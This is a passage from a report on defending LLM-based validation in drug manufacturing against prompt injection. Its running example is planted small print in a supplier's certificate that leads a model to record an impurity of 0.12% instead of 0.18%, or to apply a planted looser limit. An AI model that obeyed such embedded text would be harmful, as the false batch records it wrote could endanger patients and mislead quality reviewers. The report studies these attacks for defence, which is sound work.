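Ordinary code can stop this attack if it gets the impurity result without relying on the LLM. For example, the supplier could send its results as a data file along with the certificate, and the drug maker could keep its approved limits in a controlled database.

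| Step | Without controls | With a deterministic comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Read the result | The LLM returns 0.12% | The LLM returns 0.12%, and code reads 0.18% from the data file |
| Compare the record with the source | Nobody does this | The values differ, so the code stops the record |
| Find the limit | The LLM copies 0.15% from its prompt | Code reads 0.15% from the database |
| Apply the limit | The LLM calls 0.12% a pass | Code finds that 0.18% is too high |
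| Outcome | The batch is accepted | The company opens a deviation that shows both values |

The code has to read the result from a place that the planted text cannot affect. If it only compared the LLM's value with the limit, it would pass the batch because 0.12 is less than 0.15. If it checked that the recorded number appears somewhere in the certificate, it would find 0.12 in the planted sentence. It can check batch codes the same way, by comparing them with the purchase order and the label on the delivery.

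Comparing the drug names in a model's input and output has already worked on real safety reports, though no attacker was trying to mislead the model. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) used LLMs to translate Japanese reports to the drug maker GSK into English. Their software used dictionaries to find drug names that appeared in only the original or only the translation. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented. It missed some misspelled names when the translation also contained the correct spelling.

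Checking in both directions would help with the certificate, because 0.18 would be in the source but missing from the record. However, a certificate also contains dates, page numbers and method codes, so checking every number would raise many false alarms.

Kearns suggests, but has not tested, going further by keeping important values away from the LLM. The application would insert results from trusted tools after the LLM had written the rest of the report, so planted text could not change those results.

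The method's main drawback is that it works best where the LLM is least needed. If code can read the impurity level from a data file, the drug maker doesn't need an LLM for that field. But many suppliers send only a PDF. A reasonable compromise is to require data files for the few results that decide whether a batch is safe, and use an LLM for the rest. Small suppliers may find it difficult to provide even those files.

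### Keeping the acceptance criteria out of reach

The comparison also depends on the right limit. Suppose the planted text leaves the impurity at 0.18% but states that a revised specification allows 0.20%. The batch passes if the LLM supplies the limit, but fails if code reads it from a database that the LLM cannot edit.

The LLM should not choose which limit applies either. The pipeline should take the material's code from the purchase order, because planted text in the certificate could make the LLM return the code of a material with a limit of 0.50%.

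These measures stop outsiders, but an insider with access to the database could still change the limit. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (2026), the consultant Ulrich Köllisch recommends role-based access and a controlled registry of approved model versions. He offers no measurements, but a limit that only two named people can change is harder to tamper with than one in a prompt that many engineers edit.

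The drawback of using code is that somebody has to settle every detail in advance. For example, the code needs a rule for whether a result of 0.154% rounds down to 0.15% and passes. Code also can't apply many of the criteria in quality work, such as whether an investigation is adequate, because they require judgment.

Wording requirements more precisely can still help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, comments that reinterpreted the criterion were the most effective and made up 62 per cent of the successes that needed only one comment. If the autoclave were required to stop the cycle within ten seconds of the alarm, a contractor could not argue that stopping after four minutes is enough.

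### When the certificate itself is false

Suppose the supplier plants no text but reports 0.12% in both the certificate and the data file, although the batch contains 0.18%. The LLM records and the code reads 0.12%, the limit is correct, and the batch passes. The provenance labels are also accurate, because the value did come from the supplier.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a system could trust authenticated sources more than others. A digital signature on a supplier's certificate would show that the supplier issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the result it reports is true.

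The drug maker can detect a false certificate by testing the ingredient itself. Suppose each batch has a 10 per cent chance of being tested, and the test always detects excess impurity. A supplier that falsifies every certificate has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, chance of delivering ten bad batches without being caught. Testing each batch with a 50 per cent chance reduces this to about 0.1 per cent, but requires five times as many tests on average.

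The deterministic comparison still has some value here, because a dishonest supplier would have to falsify the result itself to pass it, and a false result is harder to explain as a misunderstanding than a misleading sentence is.

### Machine-checked proof

All these designs rely on ordinary code, which can also contain mistakes. The strongest check on code is a machine-checked proof. Someone states a property of the program in a formal language, and a person or an LLM writes a proof that the program has it for every input the statement covers. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from fixed rules.

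A proof checker tests only whether each step of a proof is valid, so a persuasive explanation cannot change its result. It would have rejected the first invalid step in the false proof that an LLM reviewer accepted in the code review experiment.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. One set of proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

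This would be valuable for software that runs medical devices, but a program without memory errors can still apply the wrong limit. The drug maker would have to prove something about the comparison itself, such as that the program passes a batch only if the impurity is at or below the limit. A program that rejects every batch also has that property, so the drug maker must also prove that the program passes every batch that meets the limit.

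Dongol (2026) describes the same problem in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, using machine-checked proofs about AI agents. Dongol counts an agent as secure if planted text cannot reveal more of the user's data than the task itself could. A monitor that blocks every action meets this definition, so a company has to check separately that the agent can do its job. The proofs concern leaks, so they do not show that an agent's records are correct. When one model plans and another reads the untrusted text, planted text cannot add actions but can still corrupt an answer.

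A proof about the comparison code has a similar limit. If the program receives a false value of 0.12%, it will follow its specification and pass the batch. The property being proved can also be wrong. An LLM working from a manipulated manual might prove that an autoclave stays within 3 °C of its target when the requirement allows only 1 °C. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the approved requirement. The statement may be only a few lines long, so this is much less work than checking the proof.

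## Human review, sign-off and audit trails

Nearly every proposal for using LLMs in validation ends with a qualified person reviewing and signing the result. Henrichmann, the consultant who explained test generation to O'Connell, warns that "human in the loop" has become a "comfort word" in the industry, because a signature does not show that the reviewer would have caught a mistake.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs validation. A company first assesses the risk without counting on the reviewer, then validates the review as part of the workflow, which requires knowing what share of false records its reviewers catch.

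### What the reviewer can see

Suppose the small print in the supplier's certificate has led the model to record an impurity of 0.12% instead of 0.18%. The table shows the information a reviewer would typically have.

| Material | Does the reviewer see it? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The finished record | Yes | Nothing, because 0.12% is below the limit of 0.15% |
| The certificate | Only by opening it | The true result of 0.18% |
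| The text that the extractor produced | Rarely | Hidden text, and anything the extractor left out |
| The full prompt | Rarely | Altered instructions, or planted text from another file |
| Records that the model did not flag | Not if the model chooses what people review | Other false passes |

Kayla Britt gives an example of the last problem in *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026). An AI agent reviews batch records "by exception", sending the quality unit only those that seem to have a problem. It checks one result against the limit for a different strength of the product, finds nothing wrong and does not flag the record. The quality unit then approves it. The error in Britt's example is accidental, but planted text that led the agent to the wrong limit would have the same effect.

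In both cases, the reviewer has to check the source, as with the discharge summaries described earlier, because reading the finished record more carefully would not help.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead them to follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which is the source of the best-known numbers. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures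 were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians, who all had 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

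The averages appear to cover all six cases. If the sound recommendations in three cases made no difference, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on the three cases with flawed recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals suggests that they would have. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations made participants in that study significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

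An October 2026 programming experiment used the task most like validation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to build small functions with an AI coding agent and make sure the result met written requirements. In some tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks did not detect, such as ignoring refunds in a billing function. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults (39 per cent).

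In 34 of the 43 failures, participants who missed a fault rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done extra checks, since participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks. But in 23 tasks they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the fault but did not recognise the fault.

Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the faults and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents did not help. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and the share of faults fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task. The 39 per cent figure is therefore at best a rough guide to how often a reviewer would notice that an autoclave test has no alarm check.

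### Would validation staff do better?

A search of two research databases in December 2026 found no experiment on automation bias in validation engineers or quality reviewers. They may be less prone to it than the participants in many studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer.

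More recent studies also suggest that training matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training was strongly protective in a breast-imaging simulation, though the sample was very small, at 20 residents.

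*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. When experts switched to the AI's answer, they were wrong more often than right (38 of 67 times). Time pressure made these errors more severe but not more frequent.

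Quality reviewers' expertise in their own tasks should help them. But they also read large volumes of similar, mostly correct records, and Henrichmann believes that even the best-qualified reviewer becomes less vigilant under these conditions. None of these experiments lasted long enough to reproduce months of such work.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's. In the certificate example, the reviewer would read the results table and enter 0.18%. The software would then show the model's 0.12%, making the mismatch obvious. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) used this order to build a research dataset. People first extracted every comparison from the papers, GPT-4 then checked their entries, and a person settled any disagreement.

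*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. However, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no statistically significant overall benefit. In the trial, 70 US clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82 per cent after seeing it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

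This result is only weak evidence that the method fails as a defence against manipulation. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians did with its help, so relying on it usually worked well. But a validation reviewer needs protection in the rare case where the model is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answers could influence the model. When the model received them along with the case, its own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it worked first. The software should therefore hide the reviewer's answer from the model as well as the model's answer from the reviewer.

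Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to warn reviewers about doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors in half of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). As with a panel of LLM judges, the signal would give no warning if the same planted text misled all the models.

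Making the source easy to check should also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A link from each value to its source would reduce the effort. But if the model chooses where the link leads, it could send the reviewer to the 0.12% in the small print, so the software should show the whole results table.

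### Re-checking a random sample

A company can also have a second person repeat a random sample of the work from the original sources. Suppose there are 200 records, four of them corrupted, and the company re-checks 20. It finds nothing if all four corrupted records are among the 180 it leaves out:

Chance of finding none = (180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65

The chance of finding at least one corrupted record is therefore about 35 per cent, assuming that the reviewer recognises every corrupted record they re-check. The last column of the table instead assumes that the reviewer recognises 39 per cent of them, the rate from the programming experiment, and that success on one record does not affect success on the next.

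| Records re-checked | Chance of finding at least one, perfect recognition | Chance of finding at least one, 39% recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 15% |
| 50 | 69% | 34% |
| 100 | 94% | 58% |
| 200 | 100% | 86% |

Even in a full re-check, a reviewer who recognises 39 per cent of corrupted records would miss 2.4 of the four on average. Finding one still helps if it leads the company to search for the others.

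Sampling works much better against widespread corruption than against isolated changes. If someone had altered the model's standing instructions and corrupted 60 of the 200 records, an error-free re-check of 20 random records would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one corrupted record. If a supplier had corrupted a single record, the same check would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore useful for monitoring a tool but unreliable for protecting a particular batch.

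The company has to draw the sample from all the records, including those that the model passed without comment. Checking the records with the lowest confidence scores helps find ordinary errors, but a model may be fully confident about a planted value. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used both low-confidence and random samples to check data from clinical trial protocols. Reviewers confirmed the LLM's decision in 35 of the 40 least confident cases and in all 24 random ones. By the formula given earlier for samples with no errors, the random sample is still consistent with an error rate of about 12 per cent.

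### Comparing human and model verdicts

If people and the model judge the same records separately, the company can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading because two judges who pass almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance can matter. An automated release check had passed 40 test cases and failed 20. Two people judged the same cases without knowing its verdicts. They agreed with it 66.7 and 63.3 per cent of the time, but the kappas were only 0.167 and 0. Approving all 60 cases without reading them would also have produced 66.7 per cent agreement, with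 a kappa of 0.

Low agreement does not show which side is right. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, rates validation as strongest when experts create the correct answers independently, and weaker when they review a sample of the judge's output afterwards. A manufacturer would also need to include enough failing records in the comparison, since ordinary production may supply very few.

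### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure reviewers is to give them records with known errors and count how many they catch. The company should use copies so that no false value can reach a real batch file. The errors should include plausible false values and missing findings as well as typing mistakes.

The trials show that planted errors work as a measurement, but it is less clear whether they also make reviewers more careful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the second round. Practice may explain some of this. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that second group had only six people. If the pattern is real, an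 occasional planted error would keep reviewers alert only briefly.

A small test also gives an imprecise result. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 75 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. Pooling results across a department would give a better estimate of how often the review process catches errors, though it could hide one weak reviewer.

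*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the reviewer's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. In validation, these records would show how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgment after seeing the model's result, and how often the result helped them.

### The cost of thorough review

Thorough review can use up much of the time an LLM saves. The MasterControl employees estimate that reviewing a batch record takes three hours, so re-checking all 200 records would take 600 hours. Re-checking 20 would take 60 hours, but about 65 per cent of the time those 20 would include none of the four corrupted records, so even a perfect reviewer would miss them. In the programming experiment, participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

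Supporters of LLMs reply that much of the old paperwork was never useful. Louie Rayal, a vice president at GSK, says in Pharmaceutical Online's *When To Trust And When To Verify AI-Enabled Validation Systems* (September 2026) that validation teams have to deliver more with fewer resources. Rayal wants AI to replace long, repetitive documents with summaries and links to the evidence, while experts make the final decisions. This is reasonable for text that repeats other documents. But a summary of test results saves time only if the reviewer does not read all the results, and omitting a result could be dangerous.

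There seem to be no good measurements of this trade-off in validation. In healthcare, where LLMs draft replies to patients' messages, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts, and that the unused ones added to what they had to read. A company should therefore time the whole process, including review and correction, before counting the hours saved.

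A sensible compromise is to review results more closely when an error would have more serious consequences. Reviewers could check the source for every result that decides whether a batch is safe, use ordinary code to compare values where possible, and re-check a random sample of the rest. The company would then knowingly accept missing some errors in less important records.

### What an audit trail can prove

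*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an LLM audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who approved them. It can show who ran which model on which file, when they ran it, and who had authorised that version of the model.

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each entry a hash, a short code that software computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do those that follow. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute every later hash, but an outside party with a copy of a recent hash could still see that it had changed.

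None of this shows that the content is correct. As with the refrigerator test, every log entry can be true, and the hashes would protect the certificate's false value as well as a correct one.

The log also cannot prove that the review was adequate. In the programming experiment, a log would have shown extra checking in more than 90 per cent of the tasks with hidden faults, but participants fixed only 39 per cent of the faults. Logs can still expose the worst cases, such as a reviewer who approves a 100-page record in 20 seconds without opening a source.

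### Reconstructing an attack

An audit trail is most useful after someone suspects a manipulation. To find out what happened, investigators need:

- The original file, exactly as it arrived. A printout or a re-saved copy may lose the hidden text.
- The extracted text, which shows what the model received and what the extractor dropped.
- The prompts in full, including the standing instructions and any passages that retrieval added.
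- The model version and its settings.
- The model's output before anyone edited it.
- Every later edit and approval, with the person's name and the time.

With these logs, investigators could run the certificate through the same model 20 times as it arrived and 20 times with the small-print sentence removed. If the model usually returns 0.12% with the sentence and always returns 0.18% without it, the sentence almost certainly caused the error. They need to repeat the test because a model can give different answers to the same input. They could then search the stored text of other files for similar wording. They should use ordinary search software for this, since an LLM that reads the logs will also read the planted text.

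The test cannot establish who wrote the sentence or why. The file's history and the supplier's own records might.

Many companies would struggle to assemble all this information, which Ojewale and colleagues describe as often scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails. Burugupalli and colleagues found that guidance commonly mentions audit trails but seldom specifies how to reconstruct the steps an AI agent took between its input and its answer.

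Some of the evidence may also be outside the company's control. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that a coding agent called Antigravity added its own instructions, which the user could neither see nor control, to the prompt. A manufacturer with a tool like this could log everything its staff typed and still not have the full prompt. It would need the vendor to keep the missing instructions, along with the exact model version, for as long as an investigation might require them.

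## What regulators and industry guidance require

The rules for computerised systems in drug and device manufacturing mainly protect records from unauthorised access and undocumented change. A supplier can plant a false impurity value in a certificate without either, because the drug maker itself gives the certificate to the model. The false record still breaks the rules' requirement for accuracy, but companies have to work out for themselves how to test a model against deliberate deception.

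In the United States, the main texts are section 11.10 of the FDA's regulation on electronic records (eCFR, *Controls for closed systems*) and the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). EU inspectors and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, have drafted two European texts, *Annex 11* on computerised systems and *Annex 22* on artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act adds a cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems.

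| Text | Status in December 2026 | Subject | Protection against a misled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11, section 11.10 | In force | Electronic records under FDA rules | A general duty of accuracy; the specific controls concern access and records |
| FDA software assurance guidance | Final, not binding | Software used to make devices or run their quality systems | A general aim that software should perform as intended |
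| EU GMP Annex 11 | 2011 version in force, revision in draft | Computerised systems in drug manufacturing | The draft covers deliberate changes to data and general security, but not misleading text |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft | AI models in drug manufacturing | Keeps LLMs out of critical uses; otherwise covers only unauthorised changes to a model |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted, not yet applicable | High-risk AI systems | Covers inputs designed to mislead a model, but probably does not reach validation tools |

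### US rules on records and software

Section 11.10 applies to closed systems, in which the people responsible for the records also control who has access. It requires companies to validate these systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance. It also requires them to limit access to authorised people, keep time-stamped audit trails, and hold staff accountable for what they sign.

Like the refrigerator test, the record with the false impurity value could satisfy almost all of these controls. Validation must also ensure that the system can "discern invalid or altered records", but a check for alterations would find nothing, because the record was wrong when the model wrote it and nobody changed it afterward.

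A more relevant control requires companies to check, where appropriate, whether the source of a data input or an operating instruction is valid. The regulation gives a terminal as an example of what to check, so the control would stop an unknown computer from sending results to the batch system. But the certificate would pass because it comes from an approved supplier by the normal route. A company could apply the same principle to the certificate's text by treating the supplier as a valid source of data but never of instructions.

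The FDA does not strictly enforce some of Part 11's provisions on validation, audit trails, and keeping and copying records, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide. This leniency does not extend to the underlying manufacturing rules. The FDA's warning letter to Purolea cited one of those rules, which makes the quality unit responsible for approving specifications and procedures.

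The software assurance guidance is more recent and explicitly covers AI tools, but it applies only to device makers. It took effect as a recommendation on 3 February 2026, a day after the FDA's device rules incorporated most of the international quality standard ISO 13485. A manufacturer has to establish confidence that its software is fit for its intended use, with effort that matches the risk to the device if the software fails. The guidance does not cover software that is itself a medical device, such as the program inside an infusion pump.

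The guidance covers tools that automate testing, including an LLM that writes tests for production software. If the LLM drafts a test that misses a fault in a syringe-filling machine, the fault can affect every syringe the machine fills. This risk is easy to underestimate because the LLM has no direct contact with a device.

The FDA also allows methods that suit adversarial testing, such as unscripted testing. Testers do not have to follow fixed steps, so they can revise a planted sentence after it fails, as an attacker would. Manufacturers may also draw on validation work by developers and suppliers, but a vendor's own tests are weak evidence about attacks in which the false text comes from the vendor's documents.

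Some commenters on an earlier draft complained that it did not discuss cybersecurity, according to the professional society RAPS. The final definition of software assurance concerns software that fails to perform as intended. A manipulated model fits this description, although the definition does not single out attacks.

For drugs, the FDA published separate draft guidance on AI in January 2025. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes its seven-step process for assessing whether a model is credible for a particular use. This approach differs from validating the model in general and from the European proposal to exclude a whole class of models.

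### The European drafts

The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which closed in October 2025, covered the two annexes and a revised chapter on documentation. The inspectors planned to send the Commission a final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but the European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting at the agency, give early 2027 as the publication date. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three documents as works in progress.

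The 2011 version of Annex 11 therefore remains in force, as the software vendor Scilife explains. The revision of Annex 15, the general annex on qualification and validation, will come later, with the final version due in April 2028 according to GMP Publishing. These changes also matter to manufacturers outside Europe, because anyone who exports medicines to the EU must meet its manufacturing rules.

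The draft of Annex 11 contains several provisions that would help against a manipulated model, though its drafters wrote them for other purposes:

- Companies should assess how vulnerable their data are to deliberate changes and how likely they are to detect them.
- Tests should include boundary and negative cases, meaning values just outside a limit and actions that the system should refuse. The autoclave test that never checked the alarm would fall short of this.
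- Critical data should pass between systems through validated interfaces where possible, which favours getting a supplier's results as a data file.
- If a vendor supplies the requirements or the test documents, the company should review them carefully and remains responsible for them.

The draft has gaps where LLMs differ from older software. It requires an audit trail of "all manual user interactions", which doesn't cover a model's reading of a certificate. A company could comply and still lack the prompt and extracted text that investigators would need. For critical systems that face the internet, the draft recommends penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break in. It mentions the danger of outsiders gaining access to a system and controlling it. Planted text gives an outsider some control without any access, so a test that covers only logins and firewalls would miss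 it.

The PIC/S draft has three clauses on USB sticks, including one on scanning them for malicious software, but none on documents whose text could mislead a model.

Annex 22 is stricter. It covers AI models in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI and LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other applications, qualified staff are responsible for making sure that an LLM's output is suitable.

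For some validation work, it is unclear whether an LLM's role counts as critical. An LLM that decides whether a batch passes has a critical role, and one that copies impurity results into a batch record directly affects data integrity. An LLM that writes a test for an engineer to correct has a less direct effect. The draft has no list of examples that would settle such cases.

Determinism also does little to prevent manipulation. A company could set up an LLM to give the same answer every time, but the planted sentence would still produce 0.12% every time. The benefit is that reproducible errors are easier to investigate.

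The rest of the PIC/S draft is about ordinary performance. Test data should cover common and rare inputs, and companies should identify inputs that may be erroneous or biased. Companies should also monitor whether the data in daily use still resemble the test data, but a certificate with one planted sentence would look like all the others. The draft does call for measures to detect unauthorised changes to a model, but planted text changes the model's answer without changing the model.

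EMA is now reconsidering the exclusion of LLMs. The consultation suggested support for allowing them, and the agency held a workshop on possible safeguards in June and July 2026. According to the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked the invited experts how reliably guardrails can contain false output, what stress tests and failure analyses would justify relying on them, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards. It also asked whether Annex 22 needs its own text on tampering and unauthorised access or whether Annex 11 covers this well enough.

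If tampering includes text that misleads a model, Annex 11 does not cover it well enough. Yet EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) allotted only 25 minutes to the presentation on cybersecurity and outsourced work, the shortest of the six topics, compared with 75 minutes for validation.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing the problem. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, security measures must address training-data tampering and inputs designed to make a model err. A sentence planted in a certificate fits the second category well.

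The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit decisions and policing, but not the validation of drug manufacturing. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system covered by those laws is high-risk if it is the product or one of its safety components and an outside body must assess the product before sale.

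An LLM inside an infusion pump could therefore be high-risk. Article 15 most likely does not apply to an LLM that only writes tests for the pump's software or to one that reads certificates in a drug factory, because neither is part of such a product. A company could still use the article as a model for its own security requirements.

The dates are also some way off. IntuitionLabs gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to EMA minutes, Commission officials still had to analyse in June 2026 what the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would mean for medicines regulation.

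### Seven control layers

Industry guidance is more open to automated decisions. *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) proposes a way to use LLMs for tasks such as reviewing batch records and handling complaints. The article appeared in the magazine of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, and builds on the society's voluntary guide to AI. The seven layers of controls follow a document from input to decision, and a company would choose among them according to risk.

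| Layer | Main controls | Bearing on a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input guardrails | Checks for valid batch numbers, templates, detection of unusual inputs | Direct, but a plausible false value looks normal |
| 2. Retrieved domain knowledge | Specifications, procedures and past quality records for the model to consult | Mixed: approved limits help, but old complaints may contain planted text |
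| 3. Model selection | Comparison of models' accuracy, openness and defences | Direct: includes detection of prompt injection |
| 4. Fine-tuning | Extra training on correct examples | Little protection, and a new target for tampering |
| 5. Output guardrails | Checks of critical details, confidence thresholds, comparison of several outputs | Direct if ordinary code compares the output with the source |
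| 6. Monitoring | Tracking of performance, comparison with human verdicts on a sample | Better at finding widespread manipulation than a single case |
| 7. Explainability and transparency | Logs of each step, analysis of how the model reached its answer | Mostly useful for investigation afterwards |

The article is mainly about hallucinations, inconsistent answers and overreliance. It mentions prompt injection only under model selection, as something a supplier's model may be able to detect. But in their advice on input guardrails, Bechmann and Albrechtsen recognise that outsiders write some of the input text, and they consider detecting unusual requests particularly important for material such as customer complaints.

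Some of the controls could help an attacker. To keep answers consistent, the software can store each answer and return it whenever it receives the same input. If the first answer was manipulated, the software will repeat it, even after the company switches to a more resistant model. Retrieval creates a similar problem, because the proposed sources include past deviations and complaints as well as approved specifications. A company could reduce this risk by taking acceptance limits only from the specifications.

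The most promising output guardrail is checking critical details such as batch numbers and drug names. It could work like the deterministic comparison that catches the false impurity value. Running several copies of the same LLM and comparing their answers is much less useful here, because it catches random variation but not a weakness that all the copies share.

A second LLM could check whether the first model's answer agrees with its sources. Bechmann and Albrechtsen warn that two LLMs can share vulnerabilities, so the second should only be a supplement in GMP work. Kohli's results for a panel of nine models support this warning.

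The seventh layer would fill a gap in the draft of Annex 11 because the layer's audit trail records the result of every step and control, as well as what people do. If the trail also included the original file and the full prompt, it would contain most of what investigators need to reconstruct an attack.

Bechmann and Albrechtsen propose these layers without reporting test results, such as how many errors or attacks each layer stopped, and they do not address cost or processing time. They expect the layers to compensate for each other's limitations, which is reasonable for random errors but less reasonable when an attacker looks for text that gets through every layer.

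### Three positions on critical decisions

Regulators and industry specialists disagree about how much authority an LLM should have over decisions that affect patients. Some would keep LLMs out of these decisions, as the draft Annex 22 does. Others would let LLMs contribute if a qualified person reviews everything, and a third group would let them decide under layered controls.

Exclusion prevents planted text from misleading the model, because the model never reads it. A company therefore does not have to estimate how often attackers will try or how well its filters will work. Drapeau's broader reason for caution is that validation evidence stays meaningful only if the system in later use is closely enough connected to the one the company tested. With an LLM, the company may be unable to inspect the training data or find out why the model gave an answer, and the vendor may change the model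 at any time.

Even if LLMs are excluded from making critical decisions, they can still influence them through tasks considered non-critical. In the skin cream example, a person decided to release the batch but relied on the LLM's summary. A ban on LLM decisions would have changed nothing unless it also covered the summary.

Drapeau favours human review and argues that drug makers already know how to manage the unpredictability of people. Employees reach different conclusions from the same information, and GMP deals with this through training, procedures, monitoring and personal responsibility. A person can also open the source document, ask the supplier about an odd result and be held accountable for the decision. Under the draft Annex 22, a company may test a model less if a person reviews its output, but it must then monitor that person's performance as it would for any manual process.

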